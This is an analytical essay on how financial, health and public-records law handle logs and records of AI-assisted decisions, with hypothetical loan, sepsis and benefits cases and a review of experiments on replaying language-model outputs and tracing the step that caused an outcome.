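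In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, asks the SEC to exempt "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" from its record-keeping rules. SIFMA argues that these are not communications between natural persons. It also wants AI-generated summaries of online meetings exempted. After a long run of penalties over text messages, firms understandably want to know what to keep, and SIFMA stresses that they would still have a duty to supervise employees.

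The proposed wording would still considerably reduce what firms must keep, because it covers only messages between a customer and a person who must be registered with the broker-dealer. A message that an AI agent wrote and sent without such a person's involvement arguably falls outside it, so the firm might have to keep an employee's email about a fund but not an agent's email about the same fund. If the firm doesn't keep the agent's email, a supervisor can't easily check it, even if the rules require supervision.

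The SEC seems likely to loosen its record-keeping rules, as the industry wants. Its 2026 agenda includes amendments to the rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers, and Sidley notes that it labels both "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the proposals were due in October and that one would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither appears to have been published by early December. Saurack, in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, finds firms moving toward stricter record-keeping, with lawyers advising them to classify logs of prompts and outputs as business records before they are required to. Keeping extra records can lead to storage bills and awkward discovery, but it reduces the risk that a later and stricter SEC will penalise a firm for keeping too little.

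FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report it published in December 2025, lists practices only as things that firms "may want to consider". One is continuing to monitor prompts, responses and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". The chapter also suggests "tracking which model version was used and when" and having people review outputs for errors or bias. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) finds this guidance much more specific than the previous year's report.

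FINRA's list is still only a suggestion, worded as "may want to consider" and "may include". It sets no retention period, and its purpose is to check that a tool keeps working properly, which a firm could do with a sample of outputs that it deletes after a month. The three-year period would apply only if the logs were records under Rule 17a-4, and FINRA doesn't say whether they are. The list is good on content, though, because it covers the version, the input and the output. FINRA reports that its members most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which is the task that went wrong in the loan case.

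The 2027 report, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026, discusses AI agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human checking. It suggests but does not require practices such as detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems, no access to trading or payment systems, and clear authority to shut an agent down. Detailed activity logs would show more than prompt logs do, because an agent's consequential steps are often actions in other software rather than text.

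### A field for the algorithm

Older record-keeping rules can unintentionally leave out a machine's role in a decision, and Rule 17a-3 is an example. It requires a broker-dealer to write a memorandum for every order to buy or sell a security. The eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* lists the memorandum's contents, including the terms of the order, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the price. The memorandum must also identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. It must note when the customer entered the order electronically and when the firm used its discretion to trade for the customer. The memorandum has no field for an algorithm, so a firm could complete every entry correctly for a trade that a model had proposed, and a reader would learn which employee was responsible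 for the account but not that a model was involved.

Since January 2018, Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has required investment firms to report their transactions to the national regulator. Each report must identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and a second field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the firm must give each algorithm an identifier that is unique to one set of computer code or trading strategy, use it consistently for that algorithm or version, and never reassign it to another.

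The transaction report therefore records, before anyone complains, that an algorithm made the decision and much of the information needed to identify it. One of the main purposes of these reports is to detect market abuse, and regulators could hardly investigate a suspicious pattern of trades without knowing whether a single algorithm produced it. The code identifying an algorithm is of little use unless the firm can also show what the algorithm was at the time. A companion measure, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, addresses this by requiring firms engaged in algorithmic trading to record each material change to their trading software, including its date and nature, who made it and who approved it. Firms must also keep records of the orders and transactions available to the regulator for five years.

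The field works less well when people and machines share a decision. When a person and an algorithm both take part in executing a trade, the firm names whichever has primary responsibility, using criteria it sets in advance. A trader who buys a share because a language model recommended it has presumably made the investment decision himself, so the report would name him and not the model. In the loan case, a comparable field on the refusal would likewise have named the officer but neither of the two models.

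In a May 2024 statement on AI in services to retail investors, the European Securities and Markets Authority said it expected firms to keep records of how they use AI, including decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and changes over time. The statement isn't binding and doesn't prescribe a record for each recommendation.

Under the EU AI Act, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. This applies to both providers (Article 19(2)) and deployers (Article 26(6)). The aim was to spare banks a second archive with its own rules. It probably also helps loan applicants who are refused, since financial records are usually kept for years longer than the Act's six-month minimum. These provisions don't cover lenders outside those governance rules.

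How detailed financial records are depends heavily on the activity. Trading records are the most detailed, and they are sufficient for most purposes, but the Act's logging duty does not apply to trading because it is not a listed high-risk use. The listed uses include credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Lending records are patchier. Under Article 176 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own rating models to calculate its capital must store the key data and method behind each corporate borrower's rating, along with the date and the person responsible. For consumer loans, it must store the data it used to sort them into risk grades. These records would be excellent for reconstructing decisions, but the rules exist to measure losses on money the bank has lent, so they don't cover applicants it refused.

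The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, comes closer to addressing her problem. It requires lenders to document and keep the information they use to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. The figures fed into the scoring model clearly qualify, and the letter should too if the lender relied on the file. It is less clear whether the summary qualifies, because a lender could describe it as a convenience for the officer rather than information about the applicant.

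The AI Act's clause doesn't fill these gaps, because it determines where and how long a bank keeps its logs, not what they contain. If a supplier reads Article 12 narrowly and logs only system-wide figures, the logs will contain only those figures, however many years the bank keeps them.

### What a hospital's log proves

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have "mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. The same requirement applies to health insurers and to outside companies that handle such data for hospitals or insurers. A hospital that sends patient notes to a language model must therefore have audit controls for that use, and the model's supplier generally must too. The rule doesn't specify which events to log, and it is mainly meant to prevent unauthorized access to records.

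Lawyers and compliance officers disagree about how long the logs must be kept. The Security Rule requires organisations to keep written policies for six years, along with a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the rule requires them to document. On the broad reading, this covers logs, because they are records of activity and the rule requires them. Supporters of this reading can add that the government has six years to seek civil penalties, and that investigators would need logs to examine old breaches.

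The narrow reading relies on the fact that the provision on audit controls requires a mechanism that records activity but doesn't use the word "document", although other provisions do, such as those on security incidents and on repairs to doors and locks. On this reading, the hospital must keep its logging policy and its notes on log reviews for six years, but it decides how long to keep the log entries according to risk. The narrow reading fits the text better. A cautious hospital will keep the entries for six years anyway, but one that deleted them after a year would have a respectable defence. A patient who discovered an injury in the third year might then be able to obtain the logging policy but not the entries.

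HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, but hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, must keep them for at least five years, and state laws often require longer. A record must contain enough to support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress, and its entries must be dated, timed and signed. An AI system's suggestion isn't on the list of required contents, but it becomes part of the record if someone writes it in or the software files it there.

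Certification rules supply the detail that HIPAA lacks. The US health department certifies electronic health record software, and doctors and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. The audit criteria in those rules require the software to log the date and time, the patient, the user, the type of action and which of the patient's data the user accessed. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete those entries. These criteria protect the integrity of records about as strongly as the SEC's rule for brokers does.

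A hypothetical case shows how much such a log can establish. A model estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the ward when the risk is high. One night it alerts the doctor on duty about a man with a high risk. He receives antibiotics three and a half hours later and dies. His family wants to know whether the doctor ignored the warning.

| Log entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
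|---|---|---|
| 03:10: model writes a risk score of 81 to the chart | The model ran on this patient, and its output | The version and threshold; which measurements it used |
| 03:12: doctor's account opens the chart | Someone logged in as the doctor had the chart open | Who was at the keyboard; what the screen displayed |
| 03:12: account closes the alert, reason "not clinically indicated" | The software showed an alert and received a response | Whether the doctor read it or picked the first reason on the menu |
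| 03:13: account opens blood results for 40 seconds | The results were available to the doctor after the alert | What the doctor concluded from them |
| 06:40: account orders antibiotics | Treatment began long after the alert | Whether the alert, new symptoms or a colleague prompted the order |

The entries for the score and the alert may not exist, because the audit criteria concern what users do with health information, and a hospital could meet them without logging what a model calculated. If the entries do exist, they provide a decent timeline. But the 40 seconds on the blood results fit a doctor who took the warning seriously, checked it and disagreed just as well as one who closed the alert by habit and opened the results because they were next on his list.

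An access log is better at ruling out a doctor's use of AI advice than at proving it. If the doctor's account first opened the chart at 06:30, a later claim to have weighed the chart's warning at 03:12 would look false, although a nurse might have read it out over the telephone. An entry showing that the account opened the chart by 03:12 would not prove that the doctor weighed the warning. It is also hard to prove that a doctor relied on bad advice. An order placed five seconds after a recommendation appears suggests that the doctor simply accepted it, but he may have reached the same view at the bedside ten minutes earlier.

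One certification rule does address what a clinician did with advice. Under changes that the health department adopted in 2024, certified software had to let users give feedback on decision-support alerts and had to export a record of the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. Such a record is close to the missing evidence, but the requirement covered only alerts based on fixed clinical rules, such as a warning about two drugs that interact, and not predictive models like the one for sepsis. For predictive models that the software developer supplied, the rules instead required a kind of model card with 31 items of background information on matters such as training data and testing. A model card helps a hospital choose a model but doesn't record what happened to a particular patient.

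In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping even the model card requirement as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package that would remove more than half of all certification criteria. HIPAA's audit controls would still bind hospitals if the package were adopted, but they are less specific than the certification criteria, so a hospital's log would depend more on what its supplier chose to build.

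Patients whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment can in some ways learn more about the decision than patients who want to know how a doctor decided. The Labor Department's claims rules for employer health plans let someone whose claim was denied demand copies of everything submitted, considered or generated in reaching the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it. If an AI system summarised her medical file and a reviewer then refused to cover the treatment, she can ask for the summary even if the reviewer claims never to have looked at it. This right is broader than the one under Regulation B, which covers only information the lender used. However, it applies only to records that still exist, so she cannot obtain a summary that the plan's software has discarded.

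The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require a time-stamped audit trail of every change. They cover records that other FDA regulations require, chiefly in making drugs and devices and in running clinical trials, but not ordinary hospital charts. A drug factory must keep the audit trail for as long as the record it belongs to. It must also keep a dated history of changes to the system's documentation, which helps establish which version of the system was in use at a given time.

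Part 11 has two weak points within its own field. First, it requires an audit trail of "operator entries and actions", a phrase its drafters wrote in the 1990s with people in mind. If an AI system adjusts a batch record by itself, the manufacturer would be wise to log the change, but could argue that no operator acted. Second, the FDA announced in 2003 guidance that it would not normally enforce the audit-trail requirement, leaving manufacturers to decide whether to keep a trail based on the underlying rules and the risk to the product.

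The FDA also regulates some of doctors' AI tools as medical devices. In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. This condition covers the software's design and what it displays. Neither the exemption nor HIPAA requires a hospital to record whether the clinician reviewed the basis for a recommendation about a particular patient.

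## What public-records law covers

Public-records law covers nearly everything government agencies do, while lenders and hospitals keep records under rules written for their industries. A public-records statute usually defines a record and provides for a schedule that gives each kind of record its own retention period. It also gives the public a right of access to the agency's records, subject to exemptions.

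The Federal Records Act governs the definition of a record and the retention schedules for US federal agencies. Congress passed it in 1950 on the recommendation of the Hoover Commission, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026). A separate statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, provides the right of access. FOIA applies to documents that an agency created or obtained and still controls, even if they don't count as records under the 1950 act. But in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) the Supreme Court held that FOIA doesn't oblige an agency to create or keep documents. An agency can delete a document that isn't a record without anyone's approval, and it then has nothing to give a later requester, so in practice the right of access depends on how the law defines a record.

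### The National Archives memorandum

On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, applied that definition to AI in a memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). It covers common office uses such as asking research questions, summarising documents and drafting text. Under the memorandum, using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Whether the material is a record depends on what people do with it.

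The statutory definition of a record covers only what an agency made or received and has kept or ought to keep. On that basis, the National Archives memorandum treats a model's answer held on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude as not necessarily "received" unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. Before the memorandum, this was an open question. In FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center doubted whether an agency could search material held in a company's systems. The memorandum largely relieves agencies of that problem but leaves the material unprotected.

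The words "appropriate for preservation" point the other way. They can cover material that no existing policy mentions, if the agency needs it for legal or business reasons. The memorandum gives agencies six factors to consider:

- use in official business
- reliance in decision-making
- circulation to others
- integration into the agency's systems
- the agency's control over the material
- a business or legal need to keep it

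It doesn't say how to weigh them, and each agency applies them to its own material.

The memorandum's examples are narrower than its factors. In its example about prompts, a prompt is likely to be a record if an agency system has captured and saved it and someone has circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. That example would not cover a prompt and answer that an official relied on heavily but did not save.

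Two scenarios illustrate what counts as a record. In one, an employee researches a white paper with an AI platform, then changes her topic and never uses the answers. Those answers are probably not records, even though she had turned on a log of her queries. In the other, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and pulls his AI log for its investigation, which makes the log a record. Both results are sensible, but neither scenario covers an official who uses an AI answer to decide something about a member of the public and saves nothing.

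Agencies don't have to keep every record for long. The memorandum describes a transitory record as one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy it when it is no longer useful. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later one exists.

Both categories come from General Records Schedule 5.2. These summaries omit the schedule's important exclusion of anything required as evidence of decision-making. An agency that read only the memorandum might discard an AI summary as intermediary when the schedule requires the agency to keep it. The schedule's wording should prevail because the schedule, not the memorandum, authorises destruction.

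### A benefits refusal under the memorandum

In another invented case, a man with a back injury applies to a federal agency for a disability benefit. The caseworker uploads his 300-page medical file to a commercial language model the agency licenses and asks it to list the evidence that he can still work. The model returns one page, which doesn't mention a surgeon's letter saying he can't work. The caseworker asks the model for a draft refusal, edits it and signs it. The platform deletes chats after 30 days. Two months later, the man asks why the surgeon's letter made no difference.

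| Material | Likely status under the memorandum | When the agency may destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical file | Record | When the schedule for benefit claims allows |
| Prompt, left on the platform | Probably not a record | At any time |
| Summary, left on the platform | Arguable: she relied on it, but no agency system captured it | At any time, if the agency decides it isn't a record |
| Summary, saved in the claim file | Record | With the claim file; after the letter is finished, if the agency classes it as intermediary |
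| Draft letter that only she saw | Probably not a record | At any time |
| Signed refusal letter | Record | When the schedule for such letters allows |
| Agency-wide log of staff use of AI | Not a record until the agency uses it for official business | At any time before then |

If the caseworker saved nothing, the agency may hold only the medical file and the letter. The letter needn't mention AI, and its retention schedule would be the same if she had written it herself, because the memorandum treats the use of AI as "secondary". The agency's contract would show that it had a licence for the model, but not that anyone had used the model on this claim. The first of the seven questions therefore goes unanswered unless she remembers and says so. The second is no easier to answer, because unmodified commercial software is not a record and nothing requires a note of which version ran that day.

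The medical file partly answers the third question, but it doesn't show whether she uploaded all 300 pages. The loss of the prompt is more serious, because she had asked only for evidence that he could work, and the model may have left out the surgeon's letter because it was following that instruction. An investigator who found the summary without the prompt would probably blame the model. Without the summary, nobody can answer the fourth question or compare her letter with what she had read, so the fifth and sixth can't be answered either. The seventh hardly matters because so little remains that could be altered.

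Much of this could be recovered from the agency-wide log, but under the memorandum the log becomes a record when it is used in an investigation, not when the agency merely retains it. An investigation usually starts only after someone complains, and by then the agency may have deleted the log.

The National Archives suggests that an agency may require its FOIA staff to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, because they may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The same reasoning applies to a caseworker who may have to defend a refusal on appeal. The memorandum allows, but doesn't require, a benefits agency to make her save the prompt and summary in the claim file, and both would then be records.

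### How much should count as a record

In *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026), Ramzanali and Mullins object that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". The benefits case supports their objection, because the caseworker decides whether to save the summary, and her choice largely determines whether the law protects it. An official would leave it on the platform if she had something to hide, or if she was honest but busy.

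The statute also gives their objection some support. It requires agencies to "make and preserve" adequate documentation of their decisions, and the memorandum repeats a requirement that record-keeping policies protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. On this reading, an agency that relies on an AI summary to refuse a benefit ought to document it, regardless of whose computer holds the text. The memorandum doesn't rule out this reading, but it leaves the decision to the agency. Marcum (2026), writing online about the policy, saw no sign that the public had a chance to comment on it beforehand.

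There are reasonable arguments for the narrow reading. If every prompt were a record, agencies would need a retention schedule for millions of trivial questions and would have to search them to answer FOIA requests. Prompts can contain medical and financial details, so an archive of them would attract hackers. Long-standing federal rules also exclude rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody else has seen, and many prompts serve much the same purpose, as when an official tries out an idea on a chatbot instead of a notepad.

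The comparison with notes works well for brainstorming but badly for the benefits case. A caseworker's notes come from reading the file, while the model's summary may have replaced that reading. If her notes are lost, she can still try to recall why she discounted the surgeon's letter. But if she never saw the letter, she has nothing to recall. Asking the model months later would only produce a new answer.

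Volume and privacy are good reasons not to keep every prompt from every employee, but much weaker reasons to discard the AI material behind a decision about one person's benefits. The claimant's file already contains 300 pages of medical details, so one more page adds little cost or risk. Ramzanali and Mullins's objection therefore seems right for decisions like this one, but less persuasive for everyday office use.

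### Rules that ask for more

Some American authorities had already taken a broader view. A year before the memorandum, the Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) told the owners of AI systems to capture records from them, including prompts. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) tells state and local agencies that both the input and the output are public records if the interaction relates to public business. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, prompts are subject to retention rules, and a court has held that material on an outside firm's website can be a public record. That holding is hard to reconcile with the federal approach to such material.

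A broad definition doesn't guarantee that the material survives. King County, which includes Seattle, is subject to Washington's rule. Under its *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026), Copilot chats disappear after 30 days unless the employee judges them more than transitory and saves them separately. If the caseworker worked there, her prompt would be a public record from the moment she typed it, but its survival would still depend on her saving it within 30 days. There, though, she would break the law if she let a non-transitory chat lapse.

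The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) bases retention periods on how much harm a system could do. Systems that decide applications for social or medical benefits are in the highest category. In the example schedule, agencies keep prompts and outputs from these systems for seven years, and those from systems that could cause no more than inconvenience for one year. For systems in the highest category, they also keep a history of changes to the language model and of rewritten prompts for seven years after they retire or replace the system. For the benefits refusal, these records would be enough to answer the third and fourth questions and most of the second.

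The schedule is only an example, and the seven years apply only if the agency stores prompts and outputs. According to the guidelines, storing them may be prohibitively expensive for large systems serving the public, which would include many benefits systems. An agency that decides not to store them should document its reasons, which helps an auditor but not a claimant. Log files have no fixed retention period even in the highest category. They are the most likely evidence of what the caseworker opened and whether anyone later changed the data, so the evidence for answering the fifth and seventh questions remains weak.

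Australia's technical standard for government AI is stricter on paper, since it requires agencies to provide end-to-end auditability, which it describes as the ability to trace and inspect a system's decisions and processes throughout its life. Its detailed provisions are looser. The standard suggests recording the system's version and any changes to its operation, including who made each change, on what authority and why, but an agency may switch the capture of inputs and outputs on or off. An agency could therefore keep a very good history of its system without keeping a copy of the page that the caseworker read.

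Canada regulates the decision more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to most federal departments since 2020, and it covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. A department must publish an assessment of the system's impact, document the system's decisions and give people a meaningful explanation when it refuses them a benefit. It must also secure access to the released versions of proprietary components in case an auditor or a court needs them. This last duty addresses the second question better than any of the American rules, but it suits software that a department installs. A department that rents a language model over the internet may be unable to obtain old versions. The directive also does not require a record of what the official read before agreeing with the system.

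### Asking for the chats

Access requests show what information an agency holds, at least where the agency is willing to answer. In March 2025, *New Scientist* obtained ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had entered. He had asked for help with a speech, explanations of policy and suggestions of podcasts to appear on. Felle's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to his having used a government device. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information that an authority holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf, whether or not it counts as a record. That wording suits chatbot conversations well, but one successful request doesn't show whether others will succeed.

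American results are mixed. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes two requests that succeeded in 2025. The Texas Department of Transportation released many employee conversations with ChatGPT. In Washington, two broadcasters used the state's public-records law to obtain chats from two cities. ChatGPT had written half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham asked the state to fund a Native American tribe, and other chats led to allegations of bid-rigging. The letter alone would not have revealed any of this. Because the chats still existed, reporters could answer the first, third and fourth questions and compare the model's text with what the mayor sent.

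Colorado Springs refused a television station's request for the mayor's chats. The city cited exemptions for work product prepared for elected officials and for deliberative material, which records an agency's thinking before it decides.

The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made a similar argument about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, had asked how DOGE's team at HUD used AI to choose regulations to change or repeal. HUD withheld more than 100 documents, according to Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and claimed that FOIA's deliberative-process privilege covered prompts and "deliberative AI input". FedScoop reports that other requests yielded a slide presentation on the tool, which was meant to analyse all of HUD's regulations. The slides describe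 the plan but don't include the prompts or the model's recommendations.

Harper argues that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for its claim of privilege. Elliott's *Wired* report, *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* (2026), calls it a privilege that doesn't exist. That is a little too strong, because the deliberative-process privilege is well established and a prompt asking which housing rules to repeal could reveal what officials were considering. The privilege fits the model's answers less well. *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* article, explains that preliminary material is usually protected to encourage frank discussion among public employees. The possibility of publication won't make a language model's output less frank. HUD also has to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, which should be difficult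 for a routine summary of a regulation.

When Zansberg wrote in September 2026, no court had published a decision on access to officials' chatbot conversations under FOIA or a state equivalent. He expects judges to treat these conversations as they do emails and web searches, deciding first whether the material is a record under the access statute and then whether the government has proved that an exemption applies. Democracy Forward has sued HUD and the State Department over unanswered requests for documents on their use of AI, and that case may produce a federal ruling.

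HUD's refusal damages oversight less than deletion would have. An agency that claims an exemption has to admit it holds the documents, and a judge can inspect them and order their release. If DOGE's staff had left their prompts on an outside platform and the platform had deleted them, HUD could have truthfully replied that it had nothing to disclose.

The president's own AI chats come under a different statute, the Presidential Records Act. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of his AI use.

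## What experiments show about replaying and explaining AI decisions

If the lender in the loan case had kept everything (the application file, its instructions to the language model, both version identifiers, the summary, the score and a record of each document the officer opened), an investigator would probably start by running the language model again on the same file to check that it produces the stored summary. She would then change the file and rerun the model to find out why the summary left out the letter about parental leave. Experiments with language models show that the first step often fails and that the second also has problems.

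### Why a stored prompt can give a new answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

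Rounding is part of the reason it doesn't. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, explains why the order varies. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Engineers had often blamed graphics processors, which work on many sums at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab found that this hardly matters here, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same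 answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts the lab's explanation. The lender's summary may therefore have depended on how busy the provider's server was that afternoon, and the lender can't tell this from its own log.

Keeping the random seed, the number software uses to generate its random choices, doesn't guarantee that a replay will match the original. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the randomness in choosing tokens but not the numerical variation in the underlying calculations.

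Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but the experiment doesn't show how often a summary would mention a letter in one run and omit it in the next.

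*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests when that might happen. In its tests on several kinds of processor, the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model was almost certain to omit the letter, a rerun would probably omit it too. Replay is least reliable when the possible outcomes were about equally likely, which is also when an investigator would most want to know what the model actually did.

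### Agents diverge more

An agent resends its growing transcript to the model at every step, so servers save time by reusing calculations from the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested how this reuse, called prefix caching, affects replay. The researchers gave models 80 multi-step tasks that required software tools, and repeated the tasks in ten configurations of model, number format and serving software. Every run used temperature zero, the same seed and one request at a time.

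With caching off, every repeat run produced the same tokens as the original, with identical token probabilities. Between 36% and 91% of tasks diverged from the uncached run when caching was on, depending on the configuration. Two cached runs of the same workload differed from each other on 9% to 78% of tasks. The differences usually began within the first few requests. In an agent, one changed token can alter a tool call, and the tool's output then changes everything that follows.

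When the researchers restored the cache to its earlier state, the cached runs repeated exactly, so the server was not behaving randomly. Its output depended on what it had processed beforehand, which is not part of the request and which operators don't usually record. Resetting the cache was tricky, because one program's command for erasing it reported success but left it intact.

These rates don't carry over to commercial services. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the results varied widely between configurations. The direction of the effect matters more than its size. In a companion test on school mathematics, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A lender that monitored only average accuracy would miss such changes, though they could matter a good deal to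 the applicants affected.

### What exact replay costs

Engineers can make a model's output repeatable if they accept slower service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's calculations so that they no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the standard version took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a later one took 42.

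On a shared server, making one user's answer repeatable can slow down everyone's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell by 56% compared with running all eleven normally. Its own method generates text at full speed, checks the result and redoes the part that fails. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of that method is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, and produced 15% to 324% more output than the method that makes every calculation independent of the batch.

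The overhead is therefore falling, and it seems tolerable for a lender that needs repeatable answers for a few hundred applications a day. But a lender that rents its model can't install any of these fixes itself. The provider has to offer a repeatable mode and keep offering the same one. Mahale points out that changing the processor or the serving software breaks repeatability. Keeping both the same is a strict condition but an achievable one. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, another machine of the same type with a newer driver matched the earlier results on all 80 tasks.

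Once the provider retires the model, the lender cannot replay the summary. An American applicant has five years to sue over credit discrimination, and providers withdraw many commercial models sooner than that. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This helps an applicant only if someone agrees to run the stored model for her. A lender that uses a model with openly published weights is in a better position, because it can archive the weights, software and settings together.

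For these reasons, failure to reproduce the stored summary wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with it, and replay is not a substitute for storing the output. Replay is more useful when repeated many times. If the letter is missing from 98 of 100 reruns, the fault is systematic and has probably affected other applicants, but if it is missing from only two, its omission in her case was bad luck.

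### Looking for the step that mattered

To find the cause of the refusal, an investigator has to change something and see what follows. When several steps each involve chance, the investigator also has to decide how to handle chance in the later steps. Mahale built a four-step chain to show how much depends on that decision.

Each step gives a 0 or a 1. The first and third are coin tosses that affect nothing. The second is a retrieval, such as fetching a document. It is also a coin toss, but its result affects the action and the outcome. In the fourth, the agent acts on the retrieval, copying its value nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the action both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

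A common way to measure a step's effect is to redo that step and everything after it. If the investigator redoes the retrieval, the outcome averages 0.5, so the retrieval has an effect of −0.5. Redoing the idle first step also redoes the retrieval, which comes later, so the outcome again averages 0.5. The idle step therefore gets the same score as the decisive one. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of the chain, so collecting more data wouldn't separate them.

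The alternative is to redo one step but reuse the original run's random draws for all later steps, a method statisticians call common random numbers. Redoing the idle step then changes nothing, because the retrieval comes out the same.

| Step | Effect if later steps happen afresh | Effect if later steps keep their random draws |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
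| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

This method also fails, on about one run in ten. Suppose that in the original run the retrieval was 1 and the action was the reverse, 0, which gave an outcome of 0.5. With the same draw, the action always reverses the retrieval, so if the new retrieval is 0, the action becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval, which is the decisive step, scores exactly zero, just as an idle step does. If the investigator instead holds the action at 0 and redoes only the retrieval, the outcome drops to 0.25 on average. The retrieval did affect the outcome, but its direct effect and its effect through the action cancelled out.

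The action reversed the retrieval in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. Exact cancellation also requires the two routes to carry equal weight, and it never occurred at the five other weightings Mahale tried. Real systems will seldom be so evenly balanced, but a nearly even split would still produce a misleadingly small score. An investigator who edits the summary and sees no change in the result shouldn't conclude that the summary was irrelevant.

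Two sound methods may also attribute the same outcome to different steps. Mahale compared the second measure with a rule that picks the last step with a detectable effect. The rule picked the action in all 60 test runs, while the second measure gave the retrieval the largest effect in 52. The rule finds where the outcome was settled, whereas the measure finds where the difference arose. In the loan case, this is roughly the choice between blaming the officer's signature and blaming the summary. A lender could file whichever answer suited it, and no record that the EU AI Act requires would show which question the lender had answered.

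### What the record must hold to show cause

To redo a step in an AI decision, an investigator needs a record of all the steps in order, with their inputs and outputs. She also needs the outside data as the system read it at the time, because the applicant's credit file will have changed a year later. Details of the model, the serving software and the processor let her estimate how much results vary when a step is rerun unchanged. She can't treat an effect smaller than that variation as real.

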